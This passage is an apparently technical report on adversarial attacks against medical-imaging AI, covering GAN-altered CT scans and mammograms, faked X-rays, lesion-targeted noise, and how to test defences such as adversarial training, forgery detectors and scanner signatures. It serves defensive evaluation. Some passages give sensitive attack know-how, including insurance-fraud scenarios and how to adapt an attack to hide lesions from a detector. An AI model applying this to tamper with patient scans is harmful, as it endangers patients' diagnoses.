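Mirsky and colleagues list motives for altering scans, including murder, ransom and forcing a political candidate to withdraw by faking a cancer. Samuel Finlayson, who studies attacks on medical AI, doubts the most dramatic ones. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," he told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019).

Money is a more ordinary motive. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) notes that some American doctors and hospitals already bill insurers for costlier services than they provided. It imagines an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels its photograph as melanoma. A fraudster might first send a photograph of someone else's mole. If the insurer began checking that images came from the right patient, the fraudster could instead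 faintly alter the real patient's photograph, which would leave its distinctive features in place. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) explains that such checks are feasible because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints.

A company running a drug trial would have a similar opportunity if regulators let an algorithm measure patients' improvement from images. It could add noise to the images taken after treatment. In both examples, the attacker supplies the image, so they don't need to break into a network. The *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) suggests asking of any system whether the people sending in data want a different result than the people running the algorithm do. In many uses, both may want the same result.

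There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone altering a real patient's scan to fool a detector. In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. In 2026, the hospital group UPMC and Pennsylvania's Medicaid agency said they had not seen many AI-generated fraud attempts of any kind, according to RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes*. The insurer Highmark said it was starting to see AI used for fraud and adding a tool that looks for anomalies in medical images. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a successfully altered scan would look like an ordinary one.

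### Physical routes

An attacker can also change what the instrument captures, mainly when it is a camera. For example, someone could mark a patient's skin before a dermatologist photographs it. Kügler and colleagues tested this by drawing dots and lines on skin with pen or acrylic paint, as Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022) note in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*. An endoscope is also a camera, so dye on the tissue or a smear on the lens could in principle mislead a polyp detector.

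Rotating an image to a carefully chosen angle can change a model's output, even if nothing has been marked. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical grey zone, because a dermatologist could legitimately hold the camera at any angle. A tester can easily check for this weakness by photographing the same lesion from a range of ordinary angles.

Physical attacks on medical images may be easier in one respect than those on road signs, because clinics take images in standard positions with standard exposure. An attack doesn't have to work despite changes in distance and light, as a sticker on a road sign does. The same is true of altered files, so testers can usually skip the many combinations of viewing conditions that a driving test needs.

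### What looks natural to a radiologist

An alteration to a scan looks natural only if a specialist finds it anatomically plausible. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) explains why a faint change is not enough. If invisible noise makes the software report cancer in a breast that plainly looks healthy, a radiologist can see that the output doesn't match the image. Replacing the whole image is also risky for an attacker, because the radiologist may have the patient's earlier scans and notes. Zhou and colleagues think a targeted change to the anatomy is the hardest to catch, because the image then supports the software's wrong answer.

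The argument about faint noise assumes that a radiologist reads every scan. If the software works alone, or decides which scans a person looks at, faint noise could be enough to hide a cancer.

Mirsky and colleagues showed how hard it is to make an altered scan anatomically plausible, even with nodules copied from real patients. They pasted cancerous nodules into ten healthy lung scans, mixed these with ten scans of real cancers, and asked a radiologist to find the fakes. The radiologist identified all ten but also called three of the real scans fake. The pasted nodules cut through airways, had edges that didn't line up with the surrounding tissue, and carried the noise pattern of a different scan.

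### Mammograms altered with CycleGAN

In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN on 680 mammograms (breast X-rays) from 334 patients to make healthy breasts look cancerous and cancerous ones look healthy.

Three radiologists rated how likely each image was to show cancer and whether someone had modified it. They read 60 images at 256 × 256 pixels and later 72 at 512 × 408, and half the images in each set were modified. Becker and colleagues scored the ratings by the area under the curve (AUC). For cancer, the AUC is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer image as more suspicious than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Modified images kept their original labels, so an image with its cancer removed still counted as a cancer image.

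| AUC for the three readers | 256 × 256 | 512 × 408 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer in original images | 0.85, 0.75, 0.67 | 0.78, 0.77, 0.84 |
| Finding cancer in modified images | 0.63, 0.77, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.59, 0.60 |
| Telling modified images from originals | 0.66, 0.48, 0.50 | 0.92 to 0.97 |

At the lower resolution, the changes misled only one reader, and the other two couldn't tell which images were modified. At the higher resolution, the changes impaired all three readers' diagnoses, but the readers could easily spot the modified images. Even then, the GAN did not reverse the diagnoses. The AUC would have fallen well below 0.5 if readers had consistently taken removed cancers for healthy tissue and injected cancers for real ones.

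Becker and colleagues attribute the readers' improvement at spotting altered images in the second test to artefacts, such as grid patterns, that are easier to see at higher resolution. But before that test, the readers had also learned the results of the first and roughly what artefacts to expect, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the higher resolution. Clinical mammograms have about a hundred times as many pixels as these images. The researchers did not test any detection software.

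### Lung nodules added and removed with CT-GAN

Mirsky and colleagues avoided the resolution problem by altering only a small part of each scan. CT-GAN cuts out a cube around a chosen spot, blanks its centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One version of the GAN, trained on large nodules, adds nodules, while another, trained on tiny benign ones, removes existing ones. The software then adds noise to hide the blur left by resizing and puts the cube back into the scan.

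Three radiologists with 2, 5 and 7 years of experience diagnosed 80 complete lung scans without knowing that any had been altered. Thirty had nodules injected, 30 had their nodules removed, and 20 were untouched. Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. They also ran the first 80 scans through the software that had won a $1 million lung-cancer competition in 2017. They scored the software on individual nodules as well as on whole patients, so the test covered lesion detection as well as classification.

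The table gives the share of patients with altered scans whom the radiologists or the software misdiagnosed. The figures from before the warning come from the paper's detailed counts.

| Alteration | Radiologists, before warning | Radiologists, after warning | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules injected | 99% (89 of 90 readings) | 60% | 100% (30 of 30) |
| Nodules removed | 90% (81 of 90 readings) | 87% | 87% (26 of 30) |

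The paper gives two sets of figures for how much a warning reduced the attack's success. In the introduction, success falls from 99% to 60% for injection and from 94% to 87% for removal. In the results section, it falls from 99.2% to 70% for injection and from 95.8% to 90% for removal. The second set matches the first if the software is averaged in as a fourth reader that was fooled every time. A warning can't change what software does, so including the software makes the warning look less useful than it was. The introduction's 60% is the better figure for radiologists, although it rests on only five patients' injected scans, each read three times.

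The detailed counts also contradict the paper's statement that the attack fooled the software completely. The software still reported cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose nodules CT-GAN had removed. The radiologists did so in 9 of 90 readings, so the removals fooled them 90% of the time, not 94%.

The warning helped far less with removals because a removed nodule leaves nothing suspicious to examine. When asked where nodules had been removed, the radiologists recognised only 2 of 30 removals. They also reported removals at 5 of 23 places where nothing had been removed.

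The radiologists agreed that a third of the injected nodules called for immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all of them needed follow-up. But software that reports a convincing injected nodule is working as designed, like software that detects a replica stop sign, so the 100% success rate doesn't reveal a weakness in the detector. A tester should record such cases as failures to protect the file, and count an error against the detector only when its output disagrees with what the altered image shows.

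### Can radiologists learn to spot fakes?

Zhou and colleagues ran a larger study with mammograms from 1,284 women. They trained GANs to insert or remove cancerous tissue in images of up to 1,728 × 1,408 pixels, then tested the altered images on a classifier that labelled each one as cancer or no cancer. The classifier was not an object detector, so the study doesn't show whether a detector would have put a box in the right place.

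Altering the test images changed the classifier's answer for 251 of the 363 it had previously labelled correctly (69.1%). Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and inserting it worked on 209 of 319. The network used to evaluate the GAN's images during training had almost the same design as the classifier, so the attack may be less successful against a product with a different design.

Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether 436 images, half of them fake, were real. They did not have to make a diagnosis. Next they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them. They then judged 440 new images, again half fake. The table gives results before and after this training.

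| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted | Real images recognised | All images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training showed promise, but average accuracy over all images stayed at 64%. Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The reader with 13 years spotted more fakes but also called more real images fake, which suggests that this reader became more suspicious without judging the images any better. Reporting only the share of fakes spotted would have made this look like a success.

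False alarms matter even more in practice, because very few hospital scans are likely to be fake. The best reader in the table spotted 70% of fakes and wrongly rejected 5% of real images. If one scan in 10,000 were altered, that reader would raise about 700 false alarms for every fake they caught. Checking a digital signature on the file is a more practical safeguard than asking radiologists to look for fakes.

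Higher resolution made fakes easier to spot in the CycleGAN study, but not in this one. Two of the readers also judged smaller versions, at 1,024 × 832 pixels, and were right more often on those than on the full-size images (77% against 61% for one reader, and 61% against 58% for the other). A tester therefore can't assume that a radiologist viewing a full-size scan will notice a GAN's artefacts.

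### Entirely generated X-rays

A 2026 study led by Mickael Tordjman tested newer image generators. Seventeen radiologists in six countries viewed 264 X-rays, half of them fake, according to The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*. GPT-4o made one set of fakes, showing several parts of the body, and RoentGen, a diffusion model from Stanford, made the other, all chest X-rays.

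Before the radiologists knew the study's purpose, 41% of them noticed that some images were artificial. This appears to be 7 of the 17 radiologists, although Fast Company's *It's way too easy to cheat now* treats it as the share of fake images they identified. Once warned, the radiologists told real images from fake ones with an average accuracy of 75%, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Four language models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, scored between 57% and 85%.

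The radiologists diagnosed the fake and real images about equally well, with roughly 92% accuracy, according to JUCM. The generated fractures and lung diseases were therefore realistic enough to be diagnosed as the intended conditions. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) explains that years of experience made no difference to spotting fakes, but specialists in bones and joints did better than others. Tordjman said that fake images often look "too perfect", with unnaturally smooth bones and straight spines.

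These were complete images of people who don't exist. A radiologist with a patient's earlier X-rays might have noticed a mismatch, so the results apply more to a fraudulent insurance claim than to tampering with a hospital's records. The results also don't show how well radiologists would spot a diffusion-made lesion in an otherwise real scan. A tester who needs altered scans today should try a diffusion model that fills in part of an image, because CT-GAN's 2019 results may understate what an attacker can now do.

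### Faint changes to the whole image or the lesion

Other researchers have added faint, norm-bounded noise to medical images without changing the visible anatomy. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers, not detectors, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and close-up photographs of skin. They found that fooling these models took smaller changes than fooling models trained on everyday photographs.

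They suggest two reasons. Some medical images are full of fine biological texture, so an attacker has many places where a tiny change affects the output. More importantly, developers often use networks designed for much larger and more varied collections of photographs. These networks have more capacity than the medical task needs, and their loss can rise steeply when the image changes slightly.

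The same attacks were also easy to recognise. A simple model using the classifier's internal features separated attacked images from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.98. Ma, Niu and colleagues think this is because the noise spreads far outside the lesion and produces features that ordinary images don't. But they used four standard attacks designed to fool only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the second model could try to fool both, and Apostolidis and Papakostas describe a later method, by Yao and colleagues, for hiding these features. The AUC is therefore an upper limit on the model's performance, as are the scores of patch defences on stored attacks.

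Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, confine the change to the lesion. A segmentation network outlines the lesion, and a second network generates a faint change $G(x)$ for the image $x$. If the mask $M$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is in effect

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + M \odot G(x)$$

Like a patch attack, LatAtk changes only the part of the image inside a mask, but it also uses a norm to limit the size of the change. During training, one part of the loss rewards changes to the features that contribute most to the classifier's decision, which is meant to help the attack transfer to other models. Another part penalises changes to fine texture, to make the attack harder to see. Li, Huang and colleagues report that LatAtk fooled classifiers of skin and retinal images more effectively than earlier attacks, transferred better and was better concealed.

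Confining the change removes the clue that Ma, Niu and colleagues identified, but the attack still adds only faint noise, which doesn't alter the visible diagnosis. A radiologist can still disagree when the software labels an obvious melanoma benign. The attack is more dangerous on borderline lesions because, as Finlayson and colleagues note, even specialists may be unable to determine the true label.

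Legitimate edits can also make a classifier less accurate. Apostolidis and Papakostas embedded digital watermarks, which hospitals can use to show that an image is authentic, and found that strong watermarks cut the accuracy of some CT classifiers by almost half. A test of faint changes therefore needs controls with legitimate edits, such as watermarking, compression and resizing.

A tester would adapt LatAtk to a lesion detector by replacing the classifier's loss with one that lowers the confidence of every box on the lesion. The attack would succeed if no box above the deployed confidence threshold overlapped the lesion. An attack that only changes the label from malignant to benign could leave the box in place, so a radiologist would still see the lesion marked on the screen.

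## Testing a defence for a lesion detector

If an attack lowers a detector's confidence in a tumour so much that the detector no longer marks it, a developer can restore the mark by lowering the confidence threshold, but the radiologist then has to check more marks on healthy tissue. A test of a medical defence therefore has to count both the lesions the detector finds and its false marks.

### Lesions found against false marks

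The free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) curve plots these two quantities against each other. At each confidence threshold, the tester calculates

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{\text{lesions found}}{\text{all lesions}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{false marks per scan}=\frac{\text{false marks}}{\text{scans}}$$

*Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (Setio, Traverso et al., 2016) used the curve to score LUNA16, a competition to find lung nodules in 888 CT scans. A mark counted as correct if it was no farther from a nodule's centre than the nodule's radius. The final score was the average sensitivity at seven rates of false marks, from one per eight scans to eight per scan. As with AP, a report should also give the result at the threshold the hospital uses.

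LUNA16 ignores marks on very small nodules, other abnormalities and nodules that fewer than three of four radiologists identified. This is fair on clean scans, because radiologists often disagree about what a nodule is. But an appearing attack could make a detector mark hundreds of harmless scars without changing its score, so an attack test should count these marks separately.

A patient with ten nodules also affects the curve as much as ten patients with one each. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* corrects this with a weighted curve in which each patient's lesion weights add up to 1. Attack tests need a correction like this because a cancer is easiest to hide in a patient with only one lesion.

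### Why AP@0.5 misleads on small lesions

Suppose a predicted box is the right size but 1.5 mm too far to the right and 1.5 mm too low. On a lesion 30 mm across, the IoU is 0.82. On a 6 mm nodule, it is

$$\frac{4.5^2}{2\times 6^2-4.5^2}\approx 0.39$$

Under AP@0.5, the box on the small nodule counts as a false detection and the nodule counts as missed. But the box's centre is only 2.1 mm from the nodule's, so the box would count as correct under LUNA16's criterion, and a radiologist would immediately see what it marks. If the box is three-dimensional and also 1.5 mm off in depth, the IoU falls to 0.27. An attack that shifts boxes by a millimetre or two could therefore lower AP sharply without hiding any nodules.

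One remedy is to accept less overlap. *Understanding differences in applying DETR to natural and medical images* (2024) averages AP over IoU thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 for cancerous lesions. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for biomedical image analysis, suggests using the distance between centres when only a lesion's position matters. It allows either AP or FROC and describes FROC as easier to interpret. A distance rule ignores box size, so an attack could enlarge a box to cover the whole lung without moving its centre. The tester should therefore check box sizes too.

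### What a defence costs when nobody attacks

The figures in this example are invented. A test set has 200 scans containing 250 lesions. The defended detector makes 1.6 false marks per scan, with or without an attack.

| Detector and scans | Lesions found | Sensitivity | False marks per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 225 | 90% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, attacked | 100 | 40% | 1.0 |
| Defended, attacked | 200 | 80% | 1.6 |
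| Defended, clean | 215 | 86% | 1.6 |

The attack hides 125 lesions, and the defence recovers 100 of them. Without an attack, the defence misses 10 lesions that the ordinary detector finds and adds 0.6 × 200 = 120 false marks. At the same rates, using the defence on 1,000 scans without an attack would mean 50 more missed lesions and 600 more false marks.

Comparing 90% with 86% understates how much the defence reduces detection, because the defended detector also makes more false marks. Suppose the tester raises its threshold until it makes one false mark per scan, like the undefended detector, and it then finds only 205 lesions. At this equal rate, the defended detector misses 20 more lesions than the undefended one, a drop of 8 percentage points instead of 4.

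The defence also has to recover enough lesions to justify this cost. If attackers alter a share $q$ of all scans, the defended detector finds more lesions overall only when

$$215(1-q)+200q \;>\; 225(1-q)+100q$$

which means that $q$ must exceed about 9%. With no publicly documented attack on a real patient's scan, a hospital has little reason to expect anything near that rate. A defence that runs on every scan therefore needs a clean cost close to zero.

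### Adversarial training for lung nodules

In *No Surprises*, Liu, Setio and colleagues (2020) reported adversarial training with no apparent loss of performance on clean scans. Their detector has two stages. The first proposes up to about 100 candidates per scan, and the second scores a 4-centimetre cube around each one. They retrained only the second stage, using attacks on the original network. Some of the new examples were real nodules hidden by faint noise, and others were noise patterns that the network misclassified as nodules. They also searched a nodule generator's latent codes for synthetic nodules that the network scored low, and added these to the training examples.

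The table gives the LUNA16-style average sensitivity on two clean test sets, one of 174 difficult scans and one of 272 screening scans. The last two columns give the second stage's mean confidence that a cube contains a nodule, after the researchers added attack noise.

| Added to training | Difficult scans | Screening scans | Real nodule, attacked | No nodule, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.9% | 83.6% | 0.25 | 0.82 |
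| Attack noise | 90.1% | 85.6% | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Synthetic nodules | 91.2% | 87.9% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Both | 90.5% | 86.7% | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Ordinary random noise | 92.0% | 86.3% | 0.78 | 0.18 |

The clean scores all rose, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, so it is safer to conclude only that the training did no visible harm. Training on attack noise restored the detector's confidence in real nodules almost completely, while training on synthetic nodules helped much less. The synthetic nodules were more useful on clean screening scans, where they raised sensitivity from 53.7% to 74.4% at one false mark per eight scans.

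These results don't show how many nodules the defended detector would find under attack. A mean confidence can't be converted into a FROC curve, and nobody attacked the first stage. If an attack stops the first stage from proposing a nodule, the second stage never scores it.

The attack was also probably too weak. Liu and colleagues made the noise for the cubes without nodules by attacking the undefended network. They don't state which network they attacked for the real nodules, but training with ordinary random noise raised confidence on those nodules from 0.25 to 0.78. Random noise usually gives little protection against an attack aimed at the trained model itself, so they may have attacked the undefended network for the real nodules too. An adaptive attack on both stages, scored with FROC, would show whether the defence works.

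### Newer work on detectors

In *Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a natural-looking attack to improve polyp detectors. They trained a diffusion model on polyp-free parts of colonoscopy images. The model then filled in a chosen region of a real image, while the attack steered each step towards something the detector would report as a polyp. The results resembled folds, reflections and openings in the bowel. On one dataset, 88.5% of the generated images caused a false detection.

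The researchers added these images to the training data and retrained YOLO and DETR detectors. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

| Detector and dataset | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO, Kvasir | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| YOLO, hospital's own images | 0.852 | 0.891 |
| DETR, Kvasir | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| DETR, hospital's own images | 0.693 | 0.720 |

Training on faint noise from a standard attack, APGD, raised YOLO's score on Kvasir only to 0.947. The method therefore doesn't appear to reduce performance on clean images, though each test set had only about 100 to 150 images. The study didn't attack the retrained detectors, so it doesn't show whether they resist such false polyps. A tester could check this by generating new images against the retrained detector.

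*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) tested attacks on a network that detects and locates faint objects in CT images. After adversarial training, the network was substantially more robust to two types of attack and performed as well as before on its original task. But the network assesses image quality to help choose scanner settings, so this is only indirect evidence about tumour detection.

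Natural-looking attacks may be much harder to train against. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) altered X-rays, often without changing the diagnosis in a clinician's view. With the strongest defence, adversarial training on 75% attacked examples, the classifier's AUC was 0.54 under this attack, barely better than guessing, and 0.58 to 0.60 under the other three attacks. The target was a classifier, but developers have no evidence yet that a detector would do better.

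### Spotting altered images

Another approach keeps the detector unchanged and adds a second model that flags altered scans. The only harm it does on unaltered scans is to raise false alarms, because it doesn't change the detector's output on the scans it passes. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested five such models on chest CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Two were neural networks, and three were simpler classifiers that used features from a network. The attacks added faint noise to fool a cancer classifier.

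The table shows how often each model correctly sorted images into clean and attacked. The attack, PGD, adds noise over many steps, here with a limit of 0.004 (about one grey level in 255, if pixel values run from 0 to 1). Half of the images were clean, so guessing would score 50%.

| Spotting model | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
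| Logistic regression | 94.1% | 75.6% | 93.9% |
| Support vector machine | 92.6% | 74.4% | 83.9% |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

Joel and colleagues concluded that the two networks were best and random forest worst, which holds for CT and mammography but not for MRI. On MRI scans with noise from a one-step attack, random forest was right 96.5% of the time and ResNet 73.3%. A tester should therefore choose a model for spotting attacks by using the product's own type of scan and several attacks. All the models did worse on fainter noise, but it also did less harm to the cancer classifier.

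The study also compared spotting with adversarial training, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The figures are the cancer classifier's accuracy.

| Scans | No defence | Spotting | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 50.6% | 75.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Mammography | 50.2% | 76.4% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| MRI | 50.0% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 80.0% |

The paper suggests that using both defences may be more secure, but the combination performed best only on CT. The comparison also favours spotting because it excludes the attacked images that the spotting model caught, even though someone in a hospital would still have to diagnose those patients. A fair test would count flagged scans as unread until a radiologist reads them, and would report the extra work.

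None of these attacks was designed to fool the spotting model as well. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a newer method for radiology that compares a model's predictions before and after disturbing the image, and claims that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against it. Many defences have failed after similar assurances, so a tester should have an outside team try to craft such an attack.

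Besides adding noise, an attacker can use a generator to add lung nodules to a CT scan or remove them. Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) try to detect these forgeries in *HexMIL*. They trained their model on forgeries from one generator and tested it on three others. The average AUC was 92.0%, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method. When the training forgeries came from CT-GAN, the 2019 attack described earlier, the AUC was only 84% to 86%, so a hospital shouldn't rely on old forgeries to prepare for new ones.

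In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on forgeries from ten recent image editors in chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. The detector was 99.2% accurate when trained on forgeries from all ten editors, and 93.9% accurate when four were left out of training. The second figure still includes forgeries from the six familiar editors. If accuracy on those stayed at 99.2%, the detector caught only about 86% to 88% of forgeries from the four unfamiliar editors. It also wrongly flagged about 7% of real images.

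### Protecting the file instead

A hospital can also protect the scan itself. A digital signature is a code that the scanner calculates from the file and a secret key. Software with the matching public key can check whether the file has changed since the scanner signed it, and the check fails if even one pixel is different. Access control limits who can open, replace or edit files.

| Attack | Signature made at the scanner | Access control | Defended detector |
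|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise in a stored file | Reveals the change | Blocks people without permission | May still find the lesion |
| Realistic lesion added to or removed from a stored file | Reveals the change | Blocks people without permission | No help, because the image shows the wrong anatomy |
| Change on the scanner's workstation before signing | No help | Blocks people without permission | Helps only against noise |
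| Change by staff who may edit and sign scans | No help | No help | Helps only against noise |
| Pen marks on skin or dye on tissue before the camera records it | No help | No help | May help, if training covered such changes |

A signature proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If malware on the scanner's workstation adds a nodule before signing, the altered scan still gets a valid signature. A photo of a misleading mark on a patient's skin also passes the check, because the camera signs an accurate picture of the mark.

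However, a signature is a better safeguard than any defence described above against changes made to a file after signing. It works whatever the change looks like, including when a lesion has been removed, and it doesn't reduce the detector's sensitivity on clean scans. It can't repair a scan, so the hospital also needs a protected copy or has to scan the patient again. Pontorno and colleagues note that hospitals typically manage images with outdated systems that lack robust security, so a tester can't assume that signatures or protected copies are in place.

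To test signature checks, the tester can submit a signed scan with one pixel altered, a scan with its signature deleted, and another patient's signed scan in place of the right one. The detector's software should reject all three. If it accepts unsigned files, an attacker only has to remove the signature. The software also has to check the signature before resizing or compressing the file, since those legitimate changes break the signature too.

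Unlike signatures, a robust detector may also cope with poor images. In tests by Liu and colleagues, strong random noise lowered an ordinary network's confidence in real nodules from 0.86 to 0.78, while the confidence of a network trained on attack noise stayed at 0.91. A sensible order is to protect the files first, then judge a defended detector by its performance on clean images and against attacks that signatures can't reveal.

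### Building the test set

Five searches of arXiv and PubMed on 6 December 2026 found no shared benchmark of attacks on lesion detectors, though one may exist elsewhere. This is consistent with Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), who found in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* that studies of attacks on medical images mostly concern classification and segmentation (outlining structures pixel by pixel).

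None of the nearest public resources tests a defence for a lesion detector. CT-GAN's scans and M3DSynth, a set of 8,577 CT scans altered by three generators, test whether software can spot added and removed nodules. The 90,000 images in *MedForge* do the same for other scans. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) and *CTForensics* (2026) provide collections for recognising AI-generated images. *PolypDB* (2024) includes an attack that adds noise in one step, but reports its effect on segmentation, not detection. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tests vision-language models on naturally unusual anatomy.

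A tester can run a lesion detector on the altered CT scans but has to check where the scans came from. CT-GAN's scans, M3DSynth and LUNA16 all draw on the same collection of chest scans, LIDC-IDRI. The training data of a detector built for LUNA16 may therefore include the original version of an altered test scan. All images of one patient, including altered copies, should be in the same set, either training or test.

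LIDC-IDRI covers seven institutions and many scanner models, which is a reasonable minimum. Testing on scans from at least one hospital kept entirely out of training shows whether the defence works on unfamiliar equipment. The tester also needs two sets of scans with different mixes of patients. The 272 screening scans that Liu and colleagues used follow the real screening population, in which about 73% of people have no nodules, so they give a realistic rate of false marks. But they contain only six ground-glass nodules, a faint type that is easy to miss, while the smaller set of difficult scans contains 36.

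The test set should include five versions of each scan: unaltered, with faint noise aimed at the defended detector, with a lesion added, with a lesion removed, and with harmless compression or resizing. For the noisy version, the correct answer is still the original lesions. For the versions with a lesion added or removed, the correct answer is what the altered image shows, as explained earlier, and the tester should record separately whether the system flagged the file.

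Results need to be broken down by lesion size, as *Metrics reloaded* recommends, because an overall average can hide a defence's failure on small lesions. Each size group needs many lesions to give a precise estimate. If a defended detector finds 80% of the 80 lesions in a group, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. LUNA16 counted nodules from 3 mm and Liu and colleagues from 6 mm, so overall scores from the two aren't comparable.

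Testing both detectors on the same scans makes small differences easier to judge. In the invented example, the defended detector found 10 fewer lesions on clean scans than the ordinary one. If it missed 12 lesions that the ordinary detector found and found 2 that the ordinary detector missed, the loss is probably real. If those numbers were 40 and 30, the same difference could easily be due to chance. Because lesions in one patient aren't independent, confidence intervals should come from repeatedly resampling whole patients.

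The final test is how well radiologists do with the detector. Suppose they find 75% of lesions unaided, accept every correct mark, and miss lesions independently of the detector. With the detectors in the invented example, they would find 85% of lesions under attack using the ordinary detector and 95% using the defended one. On clean scans, they would find 97.5% with the ordinary detector and 96.5% with the defended one. The defence would therefore raise the share of lesions radiologists find under attack by 10 percentage points, compared with 40 for the detector alone, and lower the share they find on clean scans by 1 point, compared with 4.

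Some radiologists may search less carefully where the detector has made no mark, and others may start ignoring marks after too many false ones. Each radiologist should therefore read the same scans without a detector, with the ordinary detector and with the defended one, in random order and several weeks apart. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of low-dose CT, treated both readers and patients as samples from larger groups, and the analysis should do the same. A result that depends on one unusually careful radiologist will then have a wide margin of error.

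## Deciding whether a defence is good enough

Whether a defence passes a test depends on how much a limited number of runs can show, which results the tester combines, how many false alarms people will accept and what the law requires.

### What a run of failed attacks shows

Suppose an attack fails in all $n$ runs of a test. If its true success rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of that many failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

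$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 runs or more, $3/n$ is close enough.

| Runs, all without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attack that works 63% of the time will still fail all three trials in one test out of 20. On the commercial cars, 28 pairings of patch and sign function failed in all three drives, but for any one pairing considered alone, those failures don't rule out a success rate as high as 63%.

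If the attack succeeds $k$ times, the upper limit is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

Statistical software lists this as the Clopper–Pearson limit. One successful attack in 300 runs raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. A tester who excludes a single success as a glitch therefore lowers the reported limit by more than a third.

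The formula also assumes a single planned test. A defence that an attack beats 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 59 runs unbeaten. If the developer submits ten equally weak versions, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. A report should include the number of versions tested before one passed.

### Why ten runs on one sign are not ten tests

Repeated runs on one sign share the same print, mounting and background, and repeated scans of one patient share the same anatomy. If the attack fails once, it will probably fail again for the same reason. Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if runs on one sign are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With $m$ runs on each sign, $n$ runs carry about as much information as

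$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose a tester makes ten runs on each of 30 signs and the attack never succeeds. If $\rho$ is 0, the 300 runs give a limit of 1.0%. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 55 runs and the limit is 5.3%. If $\rho$ is 1, they are worth 30, and the limit is 9.5%.

The tester can't estimate $\rho$ from these results, because when every run fails, the runs on each sign all have the same result whether or not they are correlated. The safest sample size is the number of signs or patients rather than the number of runs.

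What testers need to count also depends on the claim they want to make. Three hundred drives past one poster, spread over a year, can support a claim about that poster on that street. A claim about streets in general needs tests on many streets. Drives past one poster, however many, can't show an upper limit on how well a different poster would work, because attackers don't pick their designs at random from the tester's collection.

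### The mean and the worst case

Suppose a defence holds nine attacks to a success rate of 2% each, while a tenth succeeds 90% of the time. The mean success rate is 10.8%, but an attacker who can try all ten will use the tenth. In APDE, three defences had mean results within a point of each other, but their worst results were 15 points apart.

A good rule is to take the worst case over whatever the attacker chooses and the mean over whatever is left to chance:

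$$\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[S(a,c)\big]$$

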